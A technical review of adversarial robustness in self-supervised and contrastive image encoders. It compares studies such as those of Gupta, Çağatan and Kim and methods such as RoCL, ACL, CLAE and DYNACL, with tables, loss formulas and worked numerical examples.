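The exact figures also depend on the attack settings. In a later test, Gupta and colleagues report 17.1% for a self-supervised CIFAR-10 encoder under PGD, compared with 8.3% in the table, although the clean accuracy and the ℓ2 budget of 0.25 are the same. This difference of nearly nine points is larger than the gap between cross-entropy and self-supervised training in that column.

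They found a larger disadvantage in video. They trained an 18-layer network to recognise human actions, once with labels and once with each of two contrastive methods, TCLR and CVRL. On the UCF101 dataset, TCLR had much better clean accuracy than supervised training (75.5% against 59.4%), but under AutoAttack at 1/255 it had both lower accuracy (4.0% against 12.6%) and a larger relative drop.

### Taking the false negatives out

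Supervised contrastive learning stops pushing images of the same class apart and also pulls them together, so its lead over SimCLR may not come only from removing false negatives.

Gupta and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of false negatives by removing likely ones from SimCLR's loss without using labels. For each image, their method drops any negative in the batch whose feature similarity to that image exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.99, because the features are unreliable early in training, and falls to 0.7 as they improve. The table compares their method with their own reimplementations of FNC and IFND, two earlier methods for handling false negatives.

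| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| SimCLR with removal, fixed threshold of 0.9 | 93.1 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| SimCLR with removal, falling threshold | 93.5 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

Gupta and colleagues report that removal closes up to 68% of the gap to supervised contrastive learning. The 68% figure matches their result for FGSM at 16/255 and compares relative drops in accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, removal closes 5.6 points of the 10.6-point gap in absolute accuracy, or 53%.

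This comparison is the best evidence for their theory because the architecture and augmentations stay the same while the treatment of negatives changes. Better clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness, since FNC and IFND raised clean accuracy more but robustness less.

But FNC and IFND also target false negatives, and they bring clean accuracy almost to the level of supervised contrastive learning, so they presumably find many of them. If false negatives were the main cause of fragility, both methods should have improved robustness much more than they did. Gupta and colleagues suspect that treating apparent false negatives as positives does harm early in training, when these guesses are often wrong. That may be true, but it means that robustness depends on more than the number of false negatives in the loss.

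### Seven self-supervised encoders on ImageNet

Çağatan and colleagues compared public ResNet-50 checkpoints instead of training their own. Besides SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and MoCoV3, they included three methods that use no negatives. SwAV assigns the views of an image to clusters and keeps the clusters equal in size. Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by making the features uncorrelated.

They ran 34 attacks on each network. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, and the other 16 add the same "universal" perturbation to every image. A universal perturbation usually does less damage than a per-image one of the same size because it isn't tailored to the image, but an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. The drops below are relative to clean accuracy.

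| Network | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks | Drop, all attacks | Accuracy, PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 56% | 39% | 48% | 0.5% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 54% | 42% | 48% | 1.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 54% | 43% | 49% | 1.2% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 61% | 44% | 53% | 0.2% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 64% | 44% | 55% | 0.1% |
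| Supervised | 76.1% | 59% | 50% | 55% | 0.3% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 63% | 50% | 57% | 0.1% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, but their own figures are mixed. Over all attacks combined, DINO ties with the supervised network and SwAV does worse. Under per-image attacks, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV all degrade more than the supervised network.

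### Why the two studies disagree

Çağatan and colleagues say their results contradict those of Gupta and colleagues, who also tested ImageNet checkpoints. Both studies tested three self-supervised ResNet-50s (SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL), and the clean accuracies match to within 0.1 points, so these are probably the same networks. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 24.33% for SimCLR and 39.40% for BYOL, while Çağatan and colleagues measured 24.29% and 39.41%.

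The order is also nearly the same in both studies for per-image attacks. Of the four networks that both tested, BYOL loses the least in the table above, followed by the supervised network, SimCLR and SwAV. Gupta and colleagues found drops of 56% for BYOL, 63% for the supervised network and 84% for both SimCLR and SwAV under PGD at 0.25/255.

SimCLR overtakes the supervised network only when the average includes universal attacks. Under these attacks, SimCLR loses 44% of its clean accuracy and the supervised network loses 50%, but their absolute accuracies are almost identical, at 38.3% and 38.0%. SimCLR's relative drop is therefore smaller because its clean accuracy is lower to begin with.

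Which model does better on average also depends on the universal attacks chosen, and a different selection could easily reverse the result. SSP uses a pattern designed to distort a network's internal features as much as possible, and it left SimCLR with 35.1% accuracy and the supervised network with 9.4%. L4A-base, which targets the lowest layer, left SimCLR with 7.8% and the supervised network with 26.7%.

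Averaging over attacks also hides differences between networks, because it gives full weight to attacks that are of little use for comparing robustness. For example, an attack that changes a single pixel left the supervised network with 73.3% accuracy, while an attack named EADEN left every network with 0%.

The two studies differ most on PGD at 0.25/255 with 40 steps. This attack left SimCLR with 10.9% accuracy in Gupta and colleagues' test and 26.8% in Çağatan and colleagues'. The second figure is higher than the same network's accuracy under FGSM, although a well-configured PGD attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, which takes only one step. One possible cause is a step size too large for such a small perturbation budget. The weaker attack makes the gap between SimCLR and the supervised network look smaller than it is, about 9 points instead of 17.

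Studies also disagree about DINO, apparently because its ranking depends on the architecture. Gupta and colleagues found it more robust than contrastive methods and attributed this to its lack of negatives, while Çağatan and colleagues found it the weakest of all under per-image attacks. But Gupta and colleagues tested DINO as a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When Çağatan and colleagues tested transformers of the same size, DINO also did better than MoCoV3, with overall drops of 42% and 51% respectively, whereas MoCoV3 did better on ResNet-50.

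DINO's rank also depends on the perturbation budget. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, its transformer was more accurate than a supervised one under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 (51.46% against 46.99%), but less accurate under PGD at 1/255 (14.14% against 27.53%).

### What false negatives leave unexplained

BYOL uses no negatives, so its good result fits the theory of Gupta and colleagues. SwAV also uses none but does badly, which they attribute to its equal-sized clusters, since these spread the images evenly, as negatives do. MoCoV3 is much harder to explain, because it uses the same InfoNCE loss as SimCLR, including the false negatives, yet had the smallest overall drop of the eight ResNet-50s.

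The overall improvement from one MoCo version to the next consists of two separate changes, which help to narrow down the reason.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV1 | 60.6% | 66% | 77% |
| MoCoV2 | 67.7% | 64% | 39% |
| MoCoV3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 56% | 40% |
| MoCoV3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 54% | 36% |

MoCoV2 is far more robust than MoCoV1 to universal attacks but barely more robust to per-image ones. MoCoV3 improves mainly on per-image attacks. Training length doesn't explain that improvement, because most of it is present after 100 epochs, when MoCoV3's clean accuracy is close to MoCoV2's.

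Çağatan and colleagues suggest that MoCoV3 and BYOL are robust because of their projection and prediction heads and their use of momentum, the slow updating of a second encoder. Momentum seems unlikely to be the main reason, since DINO and the first two versions of MoCo also use it.

Augmentation has a large effect on robustness. Per-image attacks reduced the accuracy of BYOL trained without colour distortion from 63.77% to 22.98%, a relative drop of 64%, although Çağatan and colleagues list it as 60%. Standard BYOL lost 56%. This eight-point difference is as large as the one between BYOL and DINO. The public checkpoints differ in augmentation, so some of the differences between methods may come from augmentation.

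Longer training makes self-supervised models slightly less vulnerable. SwAV's drop under per-image attacks fell from 66% after 100 epochs to 63% after 800, and its drop under universal attacks fell from 54% to 50%. Self-supervised networks usually train for longer than supervised ones, so they have a small advantage when public checkpoints are compared. Gupta and colleagues removed this advantage on CIFAR by training every network for 1,000 epochs. This is one reason to trust their CIFAR comparison more than either set of ImageNet results as a test of the training loss.

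### Stable features in crowded classes

Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, separate the encoder's features from the classifier built on them. They find that contrastive features resist adversarial perturbations better than supervised features do. However, the classes are more entangled in the contrastive features, which limits how much the resistance helps a classifier.

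This result could reconcile the opposing claims. By the linear-head condition from the previous section, a prediction is safe if its features are farther from the decision boundary than an attack can move them. Suppose an attack moves a supervised encoder's features by 2 units and the boundary is 3 units away, so the prediction stays the same. If the same attack moves a self-supervised encoder's features by only 1 unit, but the boundary is 0.8 units away, the prediction can change. The self-supervised classifier is then easier to fool even though its features are more stable.

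Mehlman and Narayanan therefore agree with Gupta and colleagues that contrastive learning separates classes poorly, but disagree that its features are more sensitive to begin with.

One measurement by Çağatan and colleagues is consistent with this. They perturbed ImageNet images using FGSM at 0.25/255 and divided the change in the classifier's scores by the change in the features. The ratio was 3.0 for the supervised network and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the self-supervised ones, so the linear head amplified a given feature movement more when the encoder was self-supervised. Crowded classes would produce this, because separating them takes large weights in the head. But the ratio also depends on the scale of the features, and a second version based only on angles didn't show the same pattern, at 1.4 for the supervised network and 0.7 to 1.2 for the others.

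### After transfer to other tasks

Many engineers use an encoder for a task other than ImageNet classification. Çağatan and colleagues first froze their encoders and trained linear heads on nine other image datasets. The ranking was mostly the same as on ImageNet. MoCoV3 again had the smallest average drop, at 51%, while SwAV and the supervised network had the largest, at 60%.

Fine-tuning the whole network on ordinary images changed the ranking for per-image attacks. The rank correlation between a network's drop on ImageNet and its drop on the new tasks was 0.79 with linear heads but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal attacks, it stayed at 0.88 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also narrowed the overall gap between self-supervised and supervised networks.

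The CIFAR-10 results under FGSM at 0.25/255 are an extreme example. With a linear head, the supervised network had the smallest drop of the eight (53%) and SwAV the largest (79%). After fine-tuning, the supervised network had the largest drop (35%) and SwAV the smallest (17%). FGSM is a weak attack, so a stronger one might give a different order, but the reversal suggests that robustness measured on frozen features is a poor guide to robustness after fine-tuning.

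Çağatan and colleagues also used the encoders for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and for detection, where it draws boxes around objects. With frozen encoders on the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset, the self-supervised networks lost 73% to 76% of their score and the supervised network lost 78%. When the networks detected people in the INRIA dataset, the drops ranged from 75% to 85%, and the supervised network's drop was 79%.

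They suggest that the parts added for these tasks matter more than the encoder. Very strong attacks could also hide differences between encoders. One segmentation attack reduced every network's score from over 74 to below 0.6. The pattern didn't hold on COCO, a larger detection dataset, where the supervised network lost 67% and the others lost 50% to 60%.

### The ranking and the absolute level

Most of these ImageNet differences appear only under very weak attacks. A budget of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one intensity level, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would normally round the perturbation away. Attacks this small are useful for measuring a network's sensitivity, but they are hardly a realistic threat.

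At a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of the four ResNet-50s that Gupta and colleagues tested to between 0.20% and 1.89%, which leaves little difference to rank. BYOL's 1.89% was the highest, nearly three times the supervised network's accuracy. The transformers retained more accuracy, and the supervised one was clearly ahead of the others.

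Gupta and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255 budget, and both the supervised and the self-supervised network had 0.0% accuracy. Without adversarial training, choosing one over the other gives no robustness benefit at that budget.

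## Adversarial contrastive training: attacks and losses without labels

Supervised adversarial training uses the true label twice, first to find the perturbation and then to train the network on the perturbed image. Contrastive learning can replace the label by treating each image in a batch as its own class. In 2020, three methods used this idea to build adversarial examples from unlabelled images. RoCL and ACL aimed at robustness, while CLAE aimed at better accuracy on clean images.

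### Attacking the identity of an image

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, show that the contrastive loss can be rewritten as an ordinary classification loss. In a batch of 512 images with two views each, the features of the first views, divided by the temperature, become the weights of a linear classifier with 512 classes, one per image. The classifier is then used to predict which image each second view came from, and its cross-entropy loss is the contrastive loss. Unlike a normal classifier, it gets new weights with every batch.

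The instance-wise attack is PGD on this loss. Let v and v′ be two augmented views of one image. The attacker looks for

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(v + δ, v′)

where ℓ is the contrastive loss. The loss rises when the perturbed view becomes less similar to v′ or more similar to views of other images. A successful attack therefore makes the encoder take the image for a different one.

Here is an invented example with temperature 0.5 and two negatives, A and B.

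| | Similarity to positive | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| After the attack | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.48 |

Before the attack, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The positive's share of the total is 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. After the attack, they are 1.49, 4.06 and 1.00, so the positive's share falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.48. Viewed as a classifier, the encoder now assigns a probability of 0.62 to image A and 0.23 to the correct image.

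The training step keeps this perturbation fixed and changes the network's weights to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the positive's similarity is −(1 − p)/τ, where p is the positive's share, and for a negative with share q it is q/τ. On the clean view, the gradients are −0.54 for the positive and 0.30 for A. On the attacked view, they are −1.54 and 1.24. The update on the attacked view therefore pushes about three times as hard to bring the two views together and about four times as hard to separate the image from A. If a few updates bring the similarities under the same perturbation to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, the loss is then 0.62. The next time this image is used, the attack searches for a new perturbation against the changed weights.

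In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) point out that this update can create a conflict, which they call identity confusion. The loss pulls an image's clean views towards its attacked view, which now lies close to A, while also pushing the clean views away from A.

The attack also starts from scratch for every batch. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) therefore classifies it as memory-free, unlike methods that store adversarial negatives as feature vectors and update them throughout training.

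### RoCL line by line

RoCL, the method of Kim and colleagues, applies this attack to SimCLR. Write L(a, P) for the contrastive loss of a view a whose set of positives is P, with views of other images as negatives. For each image x in a batch, training then goes as follows:

1. Make two augmented views, t(x) and t′(x).
2. Attack the first view with seven PGD steps on L(t(x), {t′(x)}), and call the result t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ.
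3. Compute the main loss, L(t(x), {t′(x), t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ}).
4. Add a second term, λ · L(t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ, {t′(x)}), with λ = 1/256.
5. Update the encoder and the projection head to lower the sum.

In step 2, the budget ε is 8/255, and each PGD iteration changes a pixel value by about 1.8/255. The ε-ball is centred on the augmented view rather than the original photograph. The crop and colours change each time the image is used, so the attack starts from many versions of it during training.

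Step 3 makes the attacked view an extra positive. Because the formula adds the exponentials of the two positives before taking the logarithm, the loss pulls harder on the view that is already closer to t(x), which is the opposite of what robustness requires. For example, if t(x) has similarity 0.9 to t′(x), 0.2 to the attacked view, and 0.1 and 0.0 to two negatives, then at temperature 0.5 the gradient with respect to similarity is −0.37 for the clean positive and −0.09 for the attacked one.

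The second term partly corrects this. Its anchor is the attacked view and its only positive is t′(x), so a nearby clean view cannot make up for a distant attacked one. But its weight λ is small, and Kim and colleagues do not report a run without the term. They varied λ between 1/16 and 1/512 in shorter runs of 500 epochs, and robust accuracy stayed between 35.12% and 38.05%.

The choice of positive in this term made a larger difference. Replacing t′(x) with t(x), the view the attack started from, reduced robust accuracy from 36.71% to 29.97%, so the term seems to matter despite its low weight. The drop may occur because the attacked view and t(x) share the same crop and colours, so the encoder learns less from matching them.

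Kim and colleagues also tested other losses for the attack in step 2. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 with a linear head trained on clean images.

| Loss that the attack maximises | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Mean squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

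They conclude that the contrastive loss works best, but mean squared error was practically as good at 8/255 and gave 4.6 points more clean accuracy. An attack on the squared error only moves the features away from those of the other view and doesn't use negatives. So the attack may not need to make the image look like any particular other image, as long as it moves the features far enough.

The result for cosine similarity is odd because, for two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so the two attacks would take identical PGD steps from the same starting point. The 31-point gap must come from the lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores, or from some other difference between the runs. Kim and colleagues do not explain the gap, so it is weak evidence against cosine similarity itself.

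### Which views to attack

ACL comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They wanted a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning, and they compared three ways to put attacked views into SimCLR:

- Adversarial-to-adversarial (A2A) attacks both views of each image and contrasts the two results.
- Adversarial-to-standard (A2S) attacks one view and leaves the other clean.
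- Dual stream (DS) computes one contrastive loss on the two clean views and another on the two attacked views, then adds them with equal weight.

In the dual-stream version, the attack perturbs both views at once to drive their features apart:

max over ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε, ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(v + δ₁, v′ + δ₂)

Training then minimises ℓ(v, v′) + ℓ(v + δ₁, v′ + δ₂). Neither term compares a clean view with an attacked one. The two terms are connected only through the network's shared convolutional weights.

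Jiang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in each way and then fine-tuned it on labelled adversarial examples with the TRADES loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR, no attack | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Adversarial-to-adversarial | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| Adversarial-to-standard | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

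Ordinary SimCLR improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy almost unchanged. A2A did little better under attack and gave the lowest clean accuracy, below that of a network with no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its training objective, which requires features to agree even when an attacker has perturbed both views. Another possible reason is that A2A never trains the network on a clean view, whereas the other two variants do.

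A2S and DS differ by 0.71 points under PGD, which is too little to rank them without repeated runs. Both beat SimCLR by more than two points, which is a clearer difference. Every network in the table went through adversarial fine-tuning, so these figures do not measure how robust the features were beforehand.

### Separate batch normalisation for clean and attacked images

A2S and DS process clean and attacked images in the same network, which causes trouble in the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer computes

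(x − μ)/σ · γ + β

for each channel of the network. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are statistics of the current batch, and the layer keeps running averages of them for use after training. The scale γ and shift β are learned weights.

Suppose that a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture of the two has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. If the layer normalises with these shared statistics, it standardises neither kind of image, because clean images come out with mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and attacked images with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21.

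Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, proposed that clean and adversarial images come from different domains and need separate batch normalisation statistics. They trained a supervised ResNet-152 on ImageNet and tested it with a 2,000-step PGD attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images gave 20.9% accuracy under this attack, and dropping the clean images raised it to 39.2%. Training on both kinds with separate batch normalisation for each gave 38.3%.

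Jiang and colleagues adopted this design for ACL. The clean and attacked branches share their convolutional weights, but each has its own batch normalisation. Dual-stream pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave 40.10% robust accuracy with shared batch normalisation and 52.82% with separate batch normalisation. The shared version's robust accuracy was more than nine points lower than with no pretraining.

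At test time, the user has to choose a batch-normalization set because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, nothing reveals whether an incoming image is clean or adversarial. Jiang and colleagues show how much this choice matters for a frozen encoder by training linear heads on the same dual-stream encoder with each set.

| Normalisation set | Linear head trained on | Clean | PGD |
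|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | 91.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | Adversarial images | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial | Clean images | 79.76 | 30.31 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial images | 74.22 | 44.22 |

With the clean set, the encoder has almost no robustness, and training the head on adversarial images does not help. The convolutional weights are the same in all four rows, and the scales and shifts make up only about 9,600 of the roughly 11 million weights in a standard ResNet-18, so a tiny part of the network determines whether its features are robust. Adversarial fine-tuning removes nearly all of the difference between the two sets. The network reached 52.36% when it started from the clean set and 52.82% when it started from the adversarial one.

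Later work suggests that the original explanation is at least incomplete. Separate batch normalisation duplicates both the statistics (μ and σ) and the learned weights (γ and β). In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated one pair at a time in supervised ResNet-18s trained on both clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in percent at the budget used in training.

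| What clean and adversarial images have separately | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| Scale and shift only | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Both | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |

Separate scales and shifts gave nearly all of the benefit at both budgets. Separate statistics did almost as well at 8/255 but much worse at 16/255. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) had already found that separate statistics are unnecessary if each kind of image has its own scale and shift.

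The 2024 paper also reports that adversarial images differ from clean images in their statistics no more than noisy images do, when the noise is as large as the perturbation. It therefore proposes that the network has to learn two tasks, accuracy and robustness, and benefits from having some weights for each. This explanation fits the results better than the idea of two domains. The evidence for it comes from supervised networks, but Ho and Vasconcelos provide some support from contrastive training, where they found a smaller difference in statistics than earlier work had reported for supervised training.

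In the first row, the network with shared normalisation looks about as robust as the others under PGD at 8/255, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 7.03%. The ACL ablations use PGD, so similar failures could have gone undetected there.

### CLAE, where robustness is not the aim

Ho and Vasconcelos built CLAE to improve the features contrastive learning produces for clean images, and they state that robustness to attacks is not the goal. SimCLR chooses its views at random, so many pairs are easy to match. An adversarial view gives the encoder a harder pair to learn from.

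CLAE makes this view with a single FGSM step. The attack adds up the contrastive losses of all images in the batch and perturbs every image to increase the total. Since each image is also a negative for the others, the attack creates harder negatives as well as harder positives. Training adds the loss on these views to the ordinary contrastive loss and uses separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images.

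The gains were small. With a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR features rose from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it went from 83.27% to 83.32%, well within the reported spread between runs. Training with PGD instead of FGSM gave slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a stronger attack does not necessarily produce better training examples for clean accuracy.

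CLAE's training loss closely resembles ACL's dual stream, which also adds an ordinary contrastive loss to an adversarial one. With its clean normalisation set, ACL's frozen encoder had 91.02% clean accuracy but only 0.20% robust accuracy. An encoder can therefore train on adversarial examples throughout pretraining and still have no useful robustness, so CLAE features may not resist attacks.

### What the attack costs

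Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. ACL trains for 1,000 epochs with batches of 512 images and takes five PGD steps per batch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training takes about 98,000 batches and 490,000 PGD steps.

SimCLR passes two views of each image through the network per epoch. Dual-stream ACL passes two views five times for the attack and then four views for the update. That makes 14 passes, or about seven times as much computation, and 14,000 passes per image over 1,000 epochs. Zhang and colleagues trained their supervised networks for 110 epochs with ten attack steps, which is about 1,300 passes per image. By this rough count, pretraining with ACL takes about ten times as much computation as a supervised run on the same dataset.

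RoCL uses seven PGD steps but attacks only one view per image. Kim and colleagues report that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-sized images for 1,000 epochs took 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 graphics cards. CLAE needs only one attack step.

Pretraining only has to be done once if many later tasks share the encoder, and it can shorten later training. After a single epoch of adversarial fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues' pretrained network had 47.38% robust accuracy on held-out images. A network with random initial weights needed 74 more epochs to reach the same level.

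### Image identity and class are different targets

In adversarial contrastive training, an encoder learns to recognise an individual image under attack, but a classifier that later uses the encoder has to recognise the image's class. Recognising the individual image robustly is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying it robustly.

A classifier can be robust even if the adversarial contrastive loss is not low. Suppose an encoder maps every cat to one vector and every dog to the opposite vector, whatever small perturbation the attacker adds. A linear classifier on these features is perfectly robust, but the features do not distinguish one cat from another. If the negatives are one other cat and one dog, a cat's similarities to its positive, the other cat and the dog are 1, 1 and −1. At a temperature of 0.5, the positive gets a probability of only about 50%, and the loss is 0.70. Training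 would push the two cats apart, although the classifier does not need this.

The earlier worked example shows a milder version, in which the attack made an image look like image A. If both images show cats, the attack has changed the image's identity, but a classifier could still correctly label it "cat".

An attack can also fool a classifier without making the encoder misidentify the image. Suppose an encoder has ten features, each either +1 or −1. Nine describe the background, and no attack can change them. The tenth is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but a small perturbation can flip it. Flipping it lowers the cosine similarity between an image's two views from 1.0 to 0.8. If two negatives have similarity 0, the loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.34, and the encoder still gives the correct image a probability of 71%. However, a classifier that relies on the tenth feature now labels the cat a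 dog.

Training on the instance-wise attack would do little to make this encoder's tenth feature robust, because the background alone is enough to match the views. Random cropping reduces the problem by removing parts of the background, but two crops of one photograph still share much that has nothing to do with the animal. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) calls the general problem cross-task robustness transferability. Robustness learned on the pretraining task may not carry over to classification, even when both tasks use images from the same distribution.

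The two kinds of robustness are still related. If no perturbation moved the features, none could change the predicted identity or class. RoCL's 40.27% accuracy under class-based attacks also shows that training on identity protects the class considerably.

Measurements of the gap between label-free and label-based attacks are less clear. Ho and Vasconcelos found that adversarial examples made with the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy by only 20%, much less than label-based attacks usually do. However, their attack takes a single step, so its weakness may explain some of the difference.

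Kim and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, that identity attacks are especially good at changing the class, but they are poor evidence for it. They made instance-wise adversarial examples with RoCL and tested them on a different network, trained with supervised adversarial training. Its accuracy was 47.25%, compared with 69.83% on label-based examples made with RoCL. But when they doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255, accuracy on the instance-wise examples was almost unchanged, at 47.42%. If the perturbations were causing the errors, doubling their size should have caused more. Perhaps the images had also gone through RoCL's cropping and recolouring, which would lower the accuracy of a network not trained on such images.

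A theorem by Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, gives a condition under which identity training does protect the class. In the simplest case, with one negative per image and later tasks that have two classes, it states that

average adversarial classification loss ≤ (adversarial contrastive loss − q · ℓ₀) / (1 − q) + sampling error

Here q is the probability that two randomly drawn images have the same class, and ℓ₀ is the loss when the positive and the negative are equally similar to the image. The sampling error depends on the number of training examples and on how flexible the network is. For example, with ten equally common classes, q is 0.1. If ℓ₀ is 1 and the adversarial contrastive loss is 0.4, the average classification loss is at most 0.33 plus the sampling error.

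The theorem assumes that a positive pair consists of two images drawn independently from the same class, such as photographs of two different cats. Backgrounds would then no longer help to match the pair, and the encoder with ten features would have a high contrastive loss even without an attack. RoCL and ACL make each positive pair from a single photograph, because finding a second one of the same class would require labels, so the guarantee does not cover them.

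## Why early adversarial contrastive training fell short, and the designs that followed

Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, compared ACL with supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and linear heads trained on clean images. Under AutoAttack, ACL reached 37.62% accuracy and supervised adversarial training reached 46.23%. Without attacks in training, self-supervised and supervised learning differ by less than one point in clean accuracy on this dataset. The lack of labels therefore reduces accuracy much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

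Researchers have proposed several causes for this gap, usually together with a new training method. Ablations of these methods, which remove or change one part at a time, are the best available tests of the proposed causes.

### Augmentations that are too strong

Contrastive learning depends on strong augmentation. Two photographs of different cats share few pixels, but small, recoloured crops of them can look alike, which helps the encoder group images of the same class. Supervised adversarial training gets the classes from labels, so it usually only shifts and flips the images. RoCL and ACL kept SimCLR's strong augmentations.

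Luo and colleagues compared augmented training images with unaugmented test images, using a statistic that is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. The statistic was about six times as large for contrastive augmentations as for supervised ones. An encoder may therefore learn to resist attacks on heavily augmented images without becoming equally robust on test images.

They also augmented each training image 50 times and looked for the closest pair of images from different classes. At a budget of 8/255, the ε-balls around two images overlap if the images are less than 16/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and no classifier can then be robust on both. Earlier work had found that classes stay further apart than this under supervised augmentations, but under contrastive augmentations the smallest distance was close to zero. One likely reason is that some photographs contain large black or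 white areas, and small crops of these areas look the same whatever the photograph shows. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a few blank crops can bring the smallest distance to zero.

Luo and colleagues tested how augmentation strength s affects robustness by training models with ACL at different values of s. At s = 1, a crop can be as small as 10% of the image, and the colours change in 80% of cases. At s = 0, only horizontal flips remain. Weaker augmentation improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. The best fixed strength, around s = 0.5, reached 41.79% robust accuracy, about halfway between the results for ACL and supervised adversarial training.

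Their method, DYNACL, starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during training. With T epochs in total and a reduction every K epochs, the strength at epoch t is

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The loss changes along with it:

(1 − w) · clean contrastive loss + (1 + w) · adversarial contrastive loss, with w = λ(1 − s(t))

Luo and colleagues used T = 1,000, K = 50 and λ = 2/3, which gives these settings:

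| Epoch | Strength s | Smallest crop, share of image | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 96% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

DYNACL's encoder first learns to group images under strong augmentation, then learns to resist attacks on images that increasingly resemble the test set. DYNACL reached 45.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than three points above the best fixed augmentation strength. Its clean accuracy was 77.41%, slightly below ACL's 79.32%.

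DYNACL also uses two techniques from BYOL, including the slowly updated second encoder, but it still scored 44.92% without them. The changing loss weights contributed less than two points in a related test. Most of the gain in robustness therefore seems to come from the augmentation schedule, which supports the diagnosis.

### Attacking the original photograph

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep strong augmentation for the contrastive task but attack the unaltered image. AdvCL, the method introduced in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, did this two years before DYNACL. Its attack is

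max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(v, v′, x + δ)

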